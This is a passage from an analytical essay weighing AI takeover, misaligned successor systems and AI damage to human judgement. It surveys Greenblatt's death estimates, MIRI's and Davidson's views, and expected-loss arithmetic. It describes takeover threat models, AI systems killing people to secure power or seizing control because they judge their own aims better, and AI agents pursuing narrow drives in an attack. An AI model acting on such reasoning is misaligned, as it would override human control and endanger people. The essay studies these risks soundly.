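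One possible remedy is to penalise an AI during training whenever it persuades people of something provably false. This might make it worse at defending errors in general. But developers can do this only with questions whose answers they know, and an AI that learned not to argue persuasively for false theorems might still do so for mistaken ethical views.

Lie detectors wouldn't help, since the AI believes what it is saying. Its sincerity might even make the problem worse. The models in Carro and colleagues' debates were most persuasive when they argued for their own views. If this holds more generally, a sincere AI would have the same advantage even when it is mistaken.

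The test for near-irresistible persuasion, in which the AI argues opposite sides to different people, might resolve few ethical questions. If the AI could convince people of only one view, that view might be true, or it might only be easier to argue for. Agreement between several AI systems would be stronger evidence that a view is true, but weaker if they had all learned from similar data.

Refusing to listen to AI about ethics would also have a drawback. Most people in many past societies accepted slavery, and they would have been wrong to reject arguments against it just because those arguments were persuasive. If an AI discovered an equally serious moral mistake today, people who had decided never to let AI change their minds would keep making it.

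If everyone came to agree on a mistaken ethics, they could still change their minds, so this would not yet be epistemic damage. It would become damage if people could no longer argue with the AI on equal terms, and a permanent loss if they acted irreversibly on their new beliefs. People could therefore let the AI persuade them but delay any irreversible decision, perhaps for generations, while making sure that some communities continue to disagree. Greenblatt wants AI systems to leave long-run choices about governing Earth to humans, but that would offer little protection if the humans had already adopted the AI's view and saw no reason to wait.

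## How bad a takeover would be

AI systems that took over the world might kill everyone, or they might leave people comfortable on Earth and keep the rest of the galaxy for themselves. Most people would consider the first outcome far worse, even though humanity might lose nearly all of its possible future in both. How a takeover would affect people now alive is therefore a separate question from how it would affect the value of the long-term future.

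### How many people would die

In autumn 2025, Greenblatt published notes for Redwood Research guessing how many people would die if misaligned AI systems took over. He thought there was about a 25 per cent chance that humanity would go extinct. He also thought that about half of all living people would die on average, though the toll could range from almost nobody to everyone. He called the notes low-effort and the subject very speculative.

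Greenblatt uses "death" broadly, to include an AI changing someone's mind without consent so drastically that they become a different person. It also includes uploading, which means scanning a brain and running it on a computer, unless the person would accept this after thinking it over. He counts humanity as extinct if the takeover leads to everyone's death within 300 years.

Some people might die in the takeover itself. An AI might kill large numbers of people to improve its chances of winning, or to stop them from fighting back afterwards. A weaker AI would have more reason to do this, because it couldn't be sure of winning otherwise. Other AI systems might also kill many people in failed takeover attempts, for example by releasing a virus.

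Greenblatt was moderately persuaded by the comparison with human coups, which usually kill only a small share of a country's population. In the comments on Redwood Research's post, critics replied that coup leaders want people to rule over, while an AI may have no use for them. The objection is good, but killing people can be a mistake for an AI that is gaining power gradually. Greenblatt points out that in *AI 2027*, mass killing early on would only have risked a stronger human response, and by the end the AI systems hardly needed it. He also guesses that starting a nuclear war would kill fewer than a quarter of people.

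The largest danger in his estimate is industrial expansion after the takeover. AI systems seeking more energy and materials might build so many factories and power plants that the waste heat boiled the oceans, or they might consume the living world for fuel. Either would kill people, even if no AI aimed to harm them.

Finally, an AI might actively want to kill people or do something equally bad to them. AI systems learn from a lot of data about humans, so they could end up with strange preferences about what humans should be like. Greenblatt thinks this is unlikely, because an AI that reflected on its goals would probably end up wanting something less specific than a particular fate for the people alive at the time.

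| Cause | Chance that it kills a large share of people | Chance that it causes extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 25% | 15% |
| An active wish to kill | 8% | 4% |
| The takeover itself | No figure, but it kills about 25% of people on average | 5% |

The figures in the last row assume that industrial expansion doesn't cause extinction. The three chances of extinction add up to 24 per cent, which Greenblatt rounds to 25. In the other 75 per cent of cases, he expects about 35 per cent of people to die, so the average is

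0.25 × 100% + 0.75 × 35% ≈ 51%

or about half of everyone alive.

### The price of keeping people alive

Greenblatt thinks many people would survive because an AI would give up almost nothing by keeping them alive. The main loss would come from delay. As the universe expands, distant galaxies move permanently out of reach, so an AI that sets out later can reach fewer of them. But this happens very slowly. Suppose, as a round number, that the reachable resources disappear over about ten billion years. A year's delay would then put about one part in ten billion of them out of reach, and a month's delay about one part in 120 billion.

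An AI could expand at full speed until it had enough industry to build shelters, pause while it moved people into them, and then resume expanding. Greenblatt thinks the pause would probably last less than a month and very likely less than a year, so the AI would lose well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach. Leaving Earth in good condition would use more, but probably still less than a billionth. Keeping people only as uploads might take around a trillionth. Survivors could therefore live ordinary lives on Earth, live in shelters above boiling seas, or exist only as uploads.

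The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano had similarly estimated, in a comment on Nate Soares's essay *But why would the AI kill us?*, that killing everyone would gain an AI between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources. A trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year. People spend far more than that on things such as protecting the environment and honouring gods that Christiano is fairly sure don't exist.

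An AI might make such a small sacrifice because it cared slightly about people, or because someone else would reward it for sparing them. The reward could come from aliens it met one day who valued human survival, or through acausal trade with distant civilisations.

Greenblatt gives an 85 per cent chance that at least a small motive of this kind would exist, and a 20 per cent chance that something would stop it from working. This leaves

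0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68

or roughly a 70 per cent chance that a small motive would protect people from industrial expansion. He then adjusts for AI systems that care much more about people and for those that don't want to expand quickly. This is how he gets a 25 per cent chance that expansion would kill a large share of humanity.

Even if sparing people took few resources, an impatient AI might not do it. If a month's delay made it lose much more than a millionth of what it valued, a slight concern for humanity might not be enough. Greenblatt notes that such an AI would also have less reason to attempt a slow takeover and more reason to accept a deal.

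Competition between AI systems would be more dangerous. A few days' delay would barely reduce the total resources they could eventually reach, but it could greatly affect how much each one gets. An AI that stopped to build shelters for humans might lose most of its share to one that didn't. Christiano considers conflict between AI systems the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover.

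An AI that cared slightly about people might also never get around to helping them. People and organisations are bad at acting on minor priorities unrelated to their main work, even when these would take little effort, and a very capable AI could have the same failing. Slight concern would do little to protect people during the takeover itself, when killing them might be useful.

Greenblatt's optimism depends heavily on trade. In a later comment, he gave a 35 per cent chance that AI systems would care enough about people for their own sake to spend a ten-billionth of their resources on them. He put the chance that trade would give them enough reason at 75 per cent, provided that they care about acausal trade and nobody pays more for a different outcome. If the two were independent, at least one would be true about 84 per cent of the time. Greenblatt accepts that they are correlated, which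 would lower the figure. Without trade, his chain of reasoning gives

0.35 × 0.80 = 0.28

so industrial expansion would kill a large share of people about 72 per cent of the time, before his later adjustments. Anyone who finds payments from aliens fanciful should therefore expect many more deaths than he does. In the same comment, Greenblatt raised his own estimate of the chance that expansion would kill more than half of humanity to perhaps 35 per cent.

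### Why Yudkowsky and Soares expect everyone to die

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares work, is far more pessimistic. In *The Problem* (2025), its research leaders put the chance of human extinction at more than 90 per cent unless governments soon take aggressive action. This figure includes the chance that somebody builds a superintelligent AI and fails to align it, whereas Greenblatt assumes that a takeover has happened. The two still disagree, because even if a takeover were certain, Greenblatt's estimate would give only a 25 per cent chance of extinction.

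The institute gives several reasons why a superintelligence would kill people. People use air, water, sunlight and food, which it could put to other uses. They might also build a second superintelligence to compete with it. And its factories could make Earth uninhabitable within months. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares adds that people wouldn't be safe even if the AI mined asteroids and left Earth alone, because Earth would freeze if the AI surrounded the sun with machines to collect solar energy.

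Soares compares people to horses. The number of horses fell sharply after the invention of the car, and those that remain exist largely because some people like them. Humans might likewise survive only if AI systems enjoyed having them around.

These are strong arguments that an AI would kill people if it had no concern for them and no outside reason to spare them. Greenblatt accepts that conclusion but disagrees that an AI would be completely indifferent.

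Yudkowsky and Soares answer him most directly in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They think an AI could easily have preferences that resemble concern for humans, but that very few of these would give people good lives. An AI might decide that all animals count as people and build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous kind of animal. It might grant every wish without safeguards, so that humanity dies the first time somebody wishes for its death. Or it might keep an edited version of humanity that it found more pleasant, much as a conservationist might like to rid nature of the mosquitoes that kill children.

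In a question-and-answer session for the Bankless podcast, Yudkowsky agrees that an AI would need to care about people only a tiny bit to spare them. But he thinks getting it to care a little is the same problem as getting it to care completely, just as writing a program that occasionally behaves like Windows 11 means writing all of Windows 11.

The comparison assumes that the right kind of concern is as complicated as a modern operating system. Greenblatt means something simpler, a tendency to respect what existing beings want. He thinks AI systems could acquire this without much deliberate effort, since humans have it to some extent. One commenter replied that this generalises from a single species. Generalising from humans is more reasonable for an AI trained on human writing than it would be for an alien, but the AI can learn to describe kindness from that writing without becoming kind.

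Another critic objected that an AI could care slightly about people and still give them nothing. Someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at five cents just buys peaches, rather than spending 1 per cent of the fruit budget on apples. A billionth of the reachable universe might be a whole galaxy, and an AI that mildly preferred to keep humans alive might want the galaxy more.

Greenblatt replied that this isn't the sort of caring he means. Even people who mostly want to produce as much good as possible probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy, because they accept some limits on what they will do to others, however much they could gain. Both sides are right about the kind of mind they describe, but nobody can yet test which kind a superintelligence would have.

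The most important premise in the dispute is that an AI would have at least a slight reason to spare people. Greenblatt puts the chance of this at 85 per cent, while one commenter put it at no more than 10 to 15 per cent. If Greenblatt's figure were 12.5 per cent and nothing else changed, the chance that such a reason would protect people from industrial expansion would fall from about 70 per cent to about 10 per cent. Most of the gap between Greenblatt and the institute would disappear.

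Some of the disagreement is only about what counts as death. Soares thinks it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about something like humans, but he would say it had killed the originals if it built an improved imitation of them. He also finds it plausible that an AI would store people's brain states and sell them to aliens. Greenblatt would call that survival if the aliens revived people who were content with the arrangement.

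Soares and Christiano may also imagine different takeovers. Soares expects one AI to gain a decisive advantage quickly, so he doubts that there would be long fights over resources. Christiano considers such fights a real possibility. This difference alone should make Soares less worried about deaths, because an AI that wins easily has less need to kill anyone.

Greenblatt doesn't think people should act very differently if the expected share of deaths is 90 per cent rather than 25 per cent, since either would be terrible. That is reasonable for someone deciding whether to prevent a takeover. But a commenter on Soares's essay argued that most people care much more about whether they and their families will die than about who controls distant galaxies. So it would be wrong to tell them that death is nearly certain if it isn't, just as climate campaigners shouldn't claim that missing the next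 emissions target will kill everyone.

### What a future run by AI would be worth

*Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025) describes a common approach to improving the long-term future, which focuses on avoiding outcomes with roughly zero value. This approach counts both human extinction and misaligned AI takeover as such outcomes. Including takeover makes sense only if the AI systems would do almost nothing worthwhile with the universe.

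Yudkowsky and Soares defend that view in *Losing the Future*. They argue that happiness will exist in the distant future only if something powerful wants it to. Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, didn't need to enjoy winning. Similarly, a superintelligence might find conscious minds a less efficient way to do its work, and it would then have no reason to create them. If it started out conscious, it might even remove its own consciousness. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine machines enclosing every star within a radius of ten thousand light years to collect its energy, with nobody happy about it.

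They guess that a superintelligence is significantly less than 50 per cent likely to care about consciousness, and even less likely to care about happy experiences. They also say they don't know whether the most efficient kind of thinking is conscious. If it is, they may be greatly underestimating how much experience the machines' future would contain, though that experience wouldn't necessarily be pleasant.

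Even an AI that valued happiness might waste most of the future. It could fill the galaxies with copies of the smallest brain capable of feeling pleasure, all having the same experience forever. Yudkowsky and Soares think this would be a tragedy compared with a world of people who cared about one another and led varied lives. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters might call it the best possible outcome.

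One main reason to think that an AI-run future could be worth a lot is that AI systems might have good lives of their own. The computer scientist Richard Sutton has asked whether it would be so bad if humans were not the final form of intelligent life. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett argues that preferring human values to AI values is largely arbitrary from an impartial point of view. He strongly disagrees with many humans' values but still thinks it is good for those people to get what they want, and he would extend the same respect to an advanced AI.

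In *Why don’t you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that they care about minds whatever they are made of. They would like humanity to share the future with strange new civilisations. But an AI that takes over is unlikely to want that variety, and it may destroy young alien civilisations as well as humans. They therefore think people who value non-human minds have a particular reason to fear a takeover.

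The other reason is that AI systems might share some human values. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* argues that training on human data, or partly successful alignment, might make AI systems unwilling to let humanity die. Humans would probably be unwilling to let a civilisation of intelligent octopuses die, too. An AI with that much concern for others might also want the rest of the universe to contain good lives.

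But mild concern might not add much value to the future. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a galaxy whose rulers deliberately fill it with good lives is worth a thousand times as much as one where machines are happy only by accident. An AI that filled every galaxy with accidentally happy machines would achieve 0.1 per cent of the value of the best possible future, while one that devoted a tenth of the galaxies to good lives would achieve about 10 per cent. What the AI chooses to create could therefore matter much more than whether it has feelings.

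### Futures worse than an empty universe

The worst outcomes would contain enormous amounts of suffering. Researchers call the danger of such outcomes s-risk, short for suffering risk. An AI might cause such suffering without being cruel, if it needed to run huge numbers of simulated minds and didn't care how they felt.

An AI might also have distorted preferences about people. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine one that satisfies every human desire, including those for spite and revenge, and fills the world with pain. Greenblatt thinks that preferences left over from training could produce futures somewhat worse than nothing, though probably much less bad than if an AI were trying to cause as much suffering as possible. He also mentions that an AI might threaten to hurt humans to get what it wanted from someone who cared about them, and then carry out the threat.

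These outcomes seem much less likely than an empty universe, but they could still have a large effect on the average. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that the future after a takeover is worth nothing, a 15 per cent chance that it is worth 30 per cent as much as the best future people could achieve, and a 5 per cent chance that it is as bad as the best future is good. Its expected value is then

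0.80 × 0 + 0.15 × 0.30 + 0.05 × (−1) = −0.005

or slightly worse than nothing. Halving the chance of the worst outcome, and adding the difference to the chance of an empty universe, would make the total positive. Nobody knows these probabilities well enough to be confident about whether an average AI-run future would be better than an empty one.

### Whether a human ruler would be better

In *Human takeover might be worse than AI takeover* (January 2025), Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, challenged the common assumption that a takeover by AI would be worse than one by a person or small group using obedient AI systems.

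Davidson expects AI systems to live up to human moral standards better than a randomly chosen person would, because evolution often rewarded humans for being selfish or cruel, and people still sometimes benefit from behaving badly when nobody is watching. AI companies can monitor their systems far more closely and work hard to reward them for being kind and honest.

But a human who took over the world wouldn't be a random person. Davidson suspects they would have the dark triad traits of narcissism, manipulativeness and a lack of empathy. Such a person might be vengeful or sadistic, which he thinks is less likely in an AI. He also expects an AI capable of taking over to be too intelligent to make some disastrous mistakes, such as mishandling threats from other powerful agents. A human ruler could avoid these mistakes only by taking good advice from AI.

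The strongest objection is that an AI that seizes power isn't typical either. Its developers were presumably trying to build a system that would never do this, so the takeover is evidence that they failed, and they may also have failed to give it good values. Davidson accepts that this makes an AI takeover look much worse. He also accepts that AI values are harder to predict than human ones, so the worst cases could be further from anything people would want.

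Davidson argues that a takeover mainly shows that the AI was unwilling to accept human control. An AI could have excellent aims and still seize power because it thought it could achieve them better than people would. In the version published by Forethought, he says that a takeover is strong evidence that an AI is unwilling to cooperate but only moderate evidence that its values are bad.

How much this helps depends on how often AI systems with good values would try to take over. Suppose that 80 per cent of powerful systems have good values, and that 5 per cent of these would take over, compared with 40 per cent of those with bad values. Good systems would then be responsible for

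(0.80 × 0.05) / (0.80 × 0.05 + 0.20 × 0.40) = 1/3

of takeovers. If 20 per cent of the good systems would take over, their share would rise to two-thirds. Davidson's argument therefore works best if good intentions do little to stop an AI from seizing power. That is an uncomfortable thing to rely on, because respect for other people's freedom is normally part of having good values.

In the discussion of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*, one commenter agreed with Davidson about a world where alignment is easy but not about one where it is hard, because AI systems would then be more likely to take over and more likely to have bad values when they did. Another pointed to the many AI systems that have learned the wrong goals and suspected that as systems become more complex, their mistaken goals might stop making sense to people at all.

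Davidson thinks AI systems will probably care about things humans can recognise, because both learn many of the same basic concepts. But he also gives a good reason to be less optimistic. Developers increasingly train AI systems on tasks a computer can score, such as writing software. This may reward useful drives that have little to do with kindness, such as a dislike of falling behind schedule. An AI with mostly such drives might do almost nothing of value with the universe.

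The attack on Hugging Face has made this concern more serious, because OpenAI's agents showed the sort of narrow drive that Davidson warned about. The attack provides little evidence about what a superintelligence would want, since the agents weren't choosing how to use the resources of a galaxy. But it makes the good behaviour of chatbots in 2025 a less reliable guide to future systems.

Some of Davidson's critics also argue that an AI is more likely than a human ruler to kill everyone, because few people want humanity to die out and most human desires involve other people, even if only as an audience or as subjects to frighten. Others reply that a dictator who no longer needed human soldiers or workers might replace most people with AI companions that were more attractive, loyal and amusing.

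The critics have the better argument about extinction. Even a terrible human ruler would probably keep some people alive, and as long as people survive, a later generation might live under a better government. But the ruler might keep them alive to hurt them. Someone who mostly fears an empty universe has reason to prefer a human ruler, while someone who mostly fears deliberate cruelty might prefer an AI with no interest in people.

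Davidson leaned towards thinking that an AI takeover would be less bad than a human one, though in his title he says only that a human takeover *might* be worse. One reader found the arguments for the opposite view stronger on balance, but with significant uncertainty. The case for Davidson's view looks stronger the closer the AI's developers came to aligning it, because the AI would then be more likely to keep some human values.

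### How moral views change the answer

Two people could agree about everything an AI would do after a takeover and still disagree about how bad the takeover would be, because they might hold different views on whose lives count and whether it is good to create new lives.

| What matters | People live comfortably on Earth while machines without feelings fill the universe | An AI kills everyone and fills the universe with happy minds | An AI kills everyone and leaves the universe without feeling |
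|---|---|---|---|
| The total welfare of everyone who will ever live | An almost total loss | Possibly very good | A total loss |
| The welfare of people now alive | Perhaps no loss at all | Terrible | Terrible |
| The survival of the human species | Mostly acceptable | Terrible | Terrible |
| Preventing bad lives, with no value in creating good ones | Little or no loss | Terrible for the people killed; the happy minds don't make up for it | Terrible for the people killed; the emptiness adds nothing to the harm |

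The last row follows from the procreation asymmetry. Someone who holds that view also has reason to worry about the suffering of AI systems.

In *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, Barnett judges work on aligning AI with human preferences from three similar moral perspectives. He thinks this work is clearly good for people now alive and for preserving the human species. If the goal is the greatest total welfare, he considers its value very uncertain and possibly close to zero, because unaligned AI systems might produce as much welfare as aligned ones. Greenblatt replied that the essay misses the most important considerations for someone with that goal. Barnett's conclusion requires unaligned AI systems to be about as likely as humans to use vast resources well, and a takeover would be some evidence that they aren't.

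The total view may also favour replacing biological humans with digital minds, which many of its supporters may not like. A commenter on Redwood Research's post calculated that the matter needed to keep one person alive in modest comfort for a second could instead perform as much computation as all of today's computers could do in about three billion years. If that computation could support happy digital minds, even a human-run government would have a reason to replace biological humans if it were trying to maximise total welfare. Another commenter accepted this argument for their own values but found the conclusion heretical. Anyone who rejects the conclusion must think that people now alive have some claim to go on living that a larger number of happier beings can't outweigh.

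How bad a takeover would be also depends on the moral standing of AI. If only conscious experiences have value, a galaxy of machines that feel nothing is worthless, however much they achieve. If it is also good for an unconscious system to get what it wants, a galaxy that an AI turned into tiny titanium cubes might have some value, because the AI wanted the cubes. And if AI systems can suffer, their treatment could become the most important fact about the future, because they might eventually far outnumber all the humans who have ever lived.

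Believing that AI systems matter doesn't make a takeover acceptable. Yudkowsky and Soares hope that humanity will one day create minds greater than its own, but they compare killing everyone who stands in the way to a supervillain's behaviour. People who want AI systems to have good lives can work towards that without letting them kill everyone else.

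## Weighing the three outcomes against one another

The three outcomes are hard to rank because they do different kinds of damage. A takeover might kill billions of people. Lasting damage to human judgement might kill nobody directly but stop people from correcting their other mistakes. A misaligned successor could lead to either of these outcomes, or its developer could find the fault in testing and lose only a few weeks' work.

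### Five points of comparison

A useful comparison of the three outcomes covers how likely each one is, how many people now alive would die, how much of the future's value humanity would lose, how long people would take to notice, and how likely they would be to recover.

Comparing losses of value requires a common unit, which Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) define using gambles in *No Easy Eutopia*. They assign a value of 0 to near-term extinction and 1 to the best feasible future, which they place at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. A future has a value of 0.5 if a guarantee of it would be as good as a coin toss between the best future and extinction. An outcome that loses 0.9 of attainable value is therefore as good as a 10 per cent chance of the best future and a 90 per cent chance of extinction, and an outcome worse than extinction loses more than 1.

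Most of the comparison then fits into one formula:

expected loss = *p* × [(1 − *r*) × *L* + *r* × *s*]

Here *p* is the likelihood of the outcome, *L* is the share of value lost if people never recover, *r* is the chance that they do recover, and *s* is the smaller loss that remains after a recovery. The expected loss already includes the chance of recovery, so reducing it again for that reason would be double counting. The formula leaves out deaths, so anyone who thinks that killing people is bad apart from its effect on the future would have to count them separately.

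The time people have to notice a fault affects *r*, and they may not have much. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the last hundred years of progress happening in ten, with people thinking no faster than they do now. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. At that pace, if people took five years to discover a fault, they would already have built fifty years' worth of new technology on top of it.

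A good test might expose a misaligned successor within days. People might notice a takeover only after they had lost the power to reverse it, as happens in one ending of *AI 2027*. Damage to judgement could take the longest to discover, because it impairs the abilities people would use to notice it.

Any comparison of the three outcomes is weakest on likelihood. Carlsmith's estimate of more than 10 per cent covers existential catastrophes from power-seeking AI, however the systems gain power. Nobody has measured how often AI systems would build misaligned successors or do lasting damage to a society's judgement.

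### Counting each disaster once

Bales notes in *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (2025) that when dangers interact, people must divide the harm among its causes carefully to avoid counting some of it twice. This mistake is easy to make with takeover, misaligned successors and damaged judgement because they overlap so much.

This example uses invented numbers. Of 100 equally likely futures, ten contain a misaligned successor. Six of these ten end in a takeover, one ends in lasting damage to judgement, and in the other three people catch the fault in time. In two of the six takeovers, the AI systems gain power by first ruining people's judgement. Of the other 90 futures, two end in a takeover by AI systems that people built themselves, and two end in lasting damage to judgement without a takeover.

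Listing the dangers separately gives ten cases of misaligned successors, eight of takeover and five of damaged judgement, or 23 disasters in total. Only 14 of the futures go wrong, because some contain more than one disaster.

The remedy is to sort futures into mutually exclusive categories by how they end. Eight of the futures end in takeover, three in lasting damage to judgement without a takeover, three in an error that people catch, and 86 in none of these. A future with both a takeover and damaged judgement counts as a takeover, because the AI systems then decide what the rest of the future is like. A misaligned successor has no category of its own because it is a step towards an ending. Its badness is the average badness of the endings it could lead to, weighted by their probabilities.

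A complete list would also need categories for gradual disempowerment and for permanent rule by a few people with obedient AI. Leaving them out simplifies the arithmetic without changing the method.

### A worked example

Suppose a takeover loses 0.9 of attainable value, lasting damage to judgement loses 0.4, and a fault that people catch loses 0.02, mostly through delay and repairs. These numbers are invented too. A misaligned successor leads to the three endings with probabilities of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3, as in the hundred futures, so its expected loss is

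0.6 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.02 = 0.586

A takeover is then the worst outcome, followed by a misaligned successor and damaged judgement. Other inputs give other rankings:

| Assumption | Takeover | Misaligned successor | Damaged judgement | Order, worst first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 0.90 | 0.586 | 0.40 | Takeover, successor, judgement |
| A takeover loses only 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.346 | 0.40 | Takeover, judgement, successor |
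| Damage to judgement is permanent and loses 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.636 | 0.90 | Takeover and judgement equal, then successor |
| Both of these changes | 0.50 | 0.396 | 0.90 | Judgement, takeover, successor |
| Only present lives count | 0.50 | 0.302 | 0.02 | Takeover, successor, judgement |

The last row gives the share of people now alive who would die. The takeover figure is Greenblatt's guess of about half. The 0.02 for damaged judgement is invented, and so is the 0.001 for a caught error, which is used to calculate the successor figure.

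A misaligned successor is bad mainly because it may lead to a takeover, so takeover ranks above it in every row. With these probabilities, that order would hold unless damaged judgement caused about four times as much loss as a takeover.

The ranking of a successor against damaged judgement is much less stable. The successor is worse only if the loss from damaged judgement is less than about two-thirds of the loss from a takeover. That fraction is less than half with the starting values, but it is four-fifths if the loss from a takeover is only 0.5, which makes damaged judgement worse than the successor. Damaged judgement is clearly the worst of the three only when it is permanent and a takeover is fairly mild. Counting only present lives restores the original order, with damaged judgement far behind.

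The worst outcome isn't always the most important one to prevent. In the hundred futures, the average loss is

(8 × 0.9 + 3 × 0.4 + 3 × 0.02) / 100 ≈ 0.085

If people prevented every misaligned successor, and those futures then went well, they would avoid about 69 per cent of this loss, because six of the eight takeovers come from successors. Preventing all damage to judgement would avoid about 35 per cent, including the two takeovers that depended on persuasion. The percentages add up to more than 100 because those two takeovers needed both a misaligned successor and damaged judgement, so preventing either would have prevented them. Both safeguards deserve credit for those takeovers when each is assessed separately, but adding the percentages counts them twice.

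### Whether people could recover their judgement

People can disagree about whether damaged judgement loses 0.4 or 0.9 even if they agree about how bad it is while it lasts. If permanent damage loses 0.9, and people have a 56 per cent chance of a complete recovery, the expected loss is

(1 − 0.56) × 0.9 ≈ 0.4

The argument for the lower figure is that people would still be alive and nothing would necessarily be keeping them confused. If most people lost their judgement through laziness or bad information, the few who kept theirs could teach the others. After a takeover, by contrast, AI systems with every advantage would be trying to keep their power. The argument is weaker if a misaligned AI damaged people's judgement on purpose, because it would then have a reason to prevent a recovery.

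A recovery also has to come before people make irreversible decisions. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, which summarises a paper by MacAskill, lists several developments that could fix the course of the future, including the settlement of space, the first immortal beings, and people's ability to alter themselves permanently. MacAskill thinks some of these are fairly likely within our lifetimes, though he isn't very confident.

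Space settlement is the clearest example. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that the first wave would claim essentially all the resources humanity will ever be able to reach, and that it could begin within years or decades if AI makes industry grow explosively. Suppose a misleading adviser persuades governments in 2050 to give every galaxy to whoever gets there first. If people regain excellent judgement in 2080, the ships will already have left, so a thirty-year lapse, which would be brief in most of history, could do nearly as much damage as a permanent one.

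### Futures that fall short of the best

Even if people keep control of the world, they may settle for a future much worse than they could have had. This is the main reason to think damaged judgement could be as bad as a takeover, although MacAskill developed the argument to compare two ways of improving the long-term future.

MacAskill (2025), in *Introducing Better Futures*, calls these surviving and flourishing. Surviving means avoiding near-term catastrophes such as extinction or permanent disempowerment, and flourishing is how good the future is if humanity avoids them. Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025) approximates the expected value of the future by multiplying the two. MacAskill's own views are close to an 80 per cent chance of surviving, followed by a future worth 10 per cent of the best feasible one. Guaranteed survival would then add

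(1 − 0.8) × 0.1 = 0.02

while guaranteed flourishing would add

0.8 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.72

or 36 times as much. Raising the value of the surviving futures from 10 to 12.5 per cent would do as much good as removing every threat to survival. But MacAskill isn't confident that flourishing deserves priority, because it may be harder to influence.

Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that a future could seem very good and still miss most of what was possible, which would help explain the low figure for flourishing. Their example is a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people live happily and do almost anything they want, without war, environmental damage or much animal suffering. This world might be billions of times smaller than a flourishing galaxy, or it might treat digital minds as property. It might fill itself with beings in constant bliss when knowledge and friendship also matter,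 or give up bliss for knowledge and friendship when only experience matters. The people living there could approve of everything and never notice the flaw, just as even the victims of slavery and other past injustices often didn't see that these were wrong.

Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that the value of a future may be the product of many factors, so one bad factor can remove most of the value. If there were ten factors and each reached 90 per cent of its ideal, the future would be worth about 35 per cent of the best one. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* objects that with hundreds of factors, the average future would be worth almost nothing and work on flourishing would become astronomically more important than work on survival, a stronger conclusion than MacAskill draws. It also objects that the model does not allow for futures worse than extinction, which are not hard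 to imagine.

Readers can test their own view with the gamble that defines the unit. If Moorhouse and MacAskill are right, a 60 per cent chance of a near-best future and a 40 per cent chance of extinction would be better than a guarantee of many futures that seem wonderful, though they admit that this isn't intuitively obvious. Someone who would rather have common-sense utopia for certain values it at more than about 0.6, so they should put the loss from damaged judgement that left people there at less than about 0.4. Someone who would take the gamble should put the loss higher.

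People may still be likely to hit a small target if they aim for it. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* compares the problem to flight. Very few ways of shaping metal produce an aeroplane, but aeroplanes are common because engineers aimed for them. If the best futures are similar, people will reach them only by working out what to aim for and changing course when they are wrong, and a society with damaged judgement could not do either.

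But the argument also makes a takeover look less bad. If people with sound judgement would get only 10 per cent of the best future's value on average, a takeover that left nothing would take away only that 10 per cent. The loss from damaged judgement depends on how value is spread across the possible futures. If every human future would be worth about 10 per cent, judgement makes little difference, and people would lose little by losing it. If one future in ten would be nearly perfect and the others nearly worthless, sound judgement may produce the good one, and losing it would then be about as bad as a takeover. MacAskill's argument therefore supports the higher figure for damaged judgement only if thinking well helps people find the best futures.

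### Several moderate harms at once

Damaged judgement could also make every other problem harder to solve. Bales uses the word "polycrisis" for a set of harms that make one another worse. His argument is that AI will cause several distinct harms, that together they will be much worse than the sum of their separate effects, and that the result will be an existential catastrophe.

He deliberately starts from mild assumptions. No person, company or country dominates the world, change is slow enough for people to follow, and no AI system has limitless ambitions. The danger comes from harms that weaken society's ability to deal with other harms:

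- Unemployment and inequality cause unrest, which makes governments less effective.
- Repeated emergencies use up money and staff, much as Covid left British health services with little spare capacity at its peaks.
- Rich people who can pay for private hospitals and gated communities have less reason to act.
- Disinformation makes it difficult for people to agree on what has gone wrong.

One of Bales's examples is the WannaCry cyberattack, which cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million. Britain could absorb that loss, but a similar attack might do far more harm during a pandemic if much of the public had stopped believing official advice.

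Bales thinks a polycrisis could lead to extreme concentration of power, gradual disempowerment, or a takeover. He accepts that people might doubt whether any AI will be ambitious and capable enough to seize a healthy society. But a divided society that had already put AI in charge of its armies would be much easier to seize.

This is a reason to judge damaged judgement by where it leads, as with a misaligned successor. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that the damage makes a later takeover succeed. Its expected loss rises from 0.4 to

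0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.55

which is close to that of a misaligned successor.

Bales claims only that a polycrisis is plausible enough to deserve attention, and he concentrates on what could go wrong. Harms can also counteract one another. For example, a dramatic accident might lead to strict rules that prevent several other disasters. AI could also make governments more capable. His argument justifies a higher figure for damaged judgement than the direct effects of that damage would suggest, but it doesn't show how much higher.

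### What would have happened without the handoff

All these losses are measured against the best feasible future. A developer deciding whether to hand power to its AI systems has to compare the handoff with whatever would happen otherwise, which may also be bad.

Suppose a careful company is slightly ahead of a careless one. If the careful company hands over control to its AI systems now, there is a 20 per cent chance of a takeover. If it waits, the careless company hands over first, and the chance is 50 per cent. If a takeover counts as a loss of 0.9, the expected loss is 0.18 from handing over now and 0.45 from waiting. Handing over now is the better choice, despite the 20 per cent chance of a takeover.

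The company may have a third option. Suppose it could give up its lead to campaign for a long pause, after which a handoff would carry only an 8 per cent risk. If the campaign failed, the careless company would go first. Campaigning would be the better choice only if its chance of success were above about 71 per cent.

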